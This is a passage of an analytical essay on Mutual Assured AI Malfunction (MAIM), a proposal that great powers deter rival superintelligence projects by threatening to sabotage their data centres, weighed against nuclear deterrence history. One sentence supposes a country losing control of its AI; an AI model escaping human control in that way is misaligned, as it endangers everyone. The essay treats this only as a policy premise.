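One response to that fear is to threaten the country in the lead. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers would fear for their survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence alone, so they would stop it with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. Knowing this, no country would try to build superintelligence alone.

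*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the proposal, adds that a country could endanger everyone by losing control of its AI. Rivals would so have a reason to stop that country's project whether they expected it to succeed or to go wrong. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says, for example, that the United States might threaten to sabotage Chinese data centres if China came close to superintelligence first, and that China or Russia might do the same if the United States were ahead.

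Under MAD, countries may build what they like because more weapons would not let them win, whereas MAIM requires countries to stop a rival before it takes a further step that might let it win everything. They would have to act on signs of progress in AI research, which are much less clear than missiles in flight.

If AI improves gradually, there is no obvious moment to strike. A country might act too early and start a war over an ordinary product, or wait until it is too late. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Deterrence requires a line that both sides recognise, and researchers have not yet agreed on where it would be.

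The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026) objects that a winner-takes-all contest removes the conditions for deterrence. Each country would race to win, perhaps deploying unfinished systems. Supporters of MAIM start from the same assumption but conclude that rivals would be desperate enough to attack. Which prediction is better depends on whether sabotage would take effect before a country won the race. A country that thought it could hide its project, or finish within weeks, would have a strong reason to race.

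The history of sabotage against nuclear programmes is not very reassuring. Attacks on the German, Iraqi and Iranian programmes may each have caused delays, but none ended a programme by itself. Norwegian commandos wrecked the plant that made Germany's heavy water in February 1943, and it was producing again within months. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq began a larger secret programme. A computer worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in Iran around 2010, yet Iran went on enriching uranium, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the site.

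None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme before 1949, although some generals wanted to, and it decided against striking China's programme before its 1964 test. MAIM would require threats against countries that already have hundreds or thousands of warheads. Cyberattacks might be less likely than bombing to start a war, especially if the attacker could deny responsibility. But they might do less damage, and a company with copies of its weights and research elsewhere could resume work once it found more chips.

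Nuclear theory does not settle which threat governments should make. Hatz describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues that countries should promise to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. Under MAIM, by contrast, countries would threaten to attack that infrastructure. A government that adopted both policies would be preparing to attack its rivals' data centres while treating an attack on its own as a cause for war.

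MAIM is more convincing as a warning that countries may try to stop a rival from building superintelligence than as a plan for stable deterrence. Stable deterrence would require governments to agree on which projects were forbidden and to let rivals see enough to know that nobody was running one. Governments that did both would have most of what they needed for an inspection agreement.
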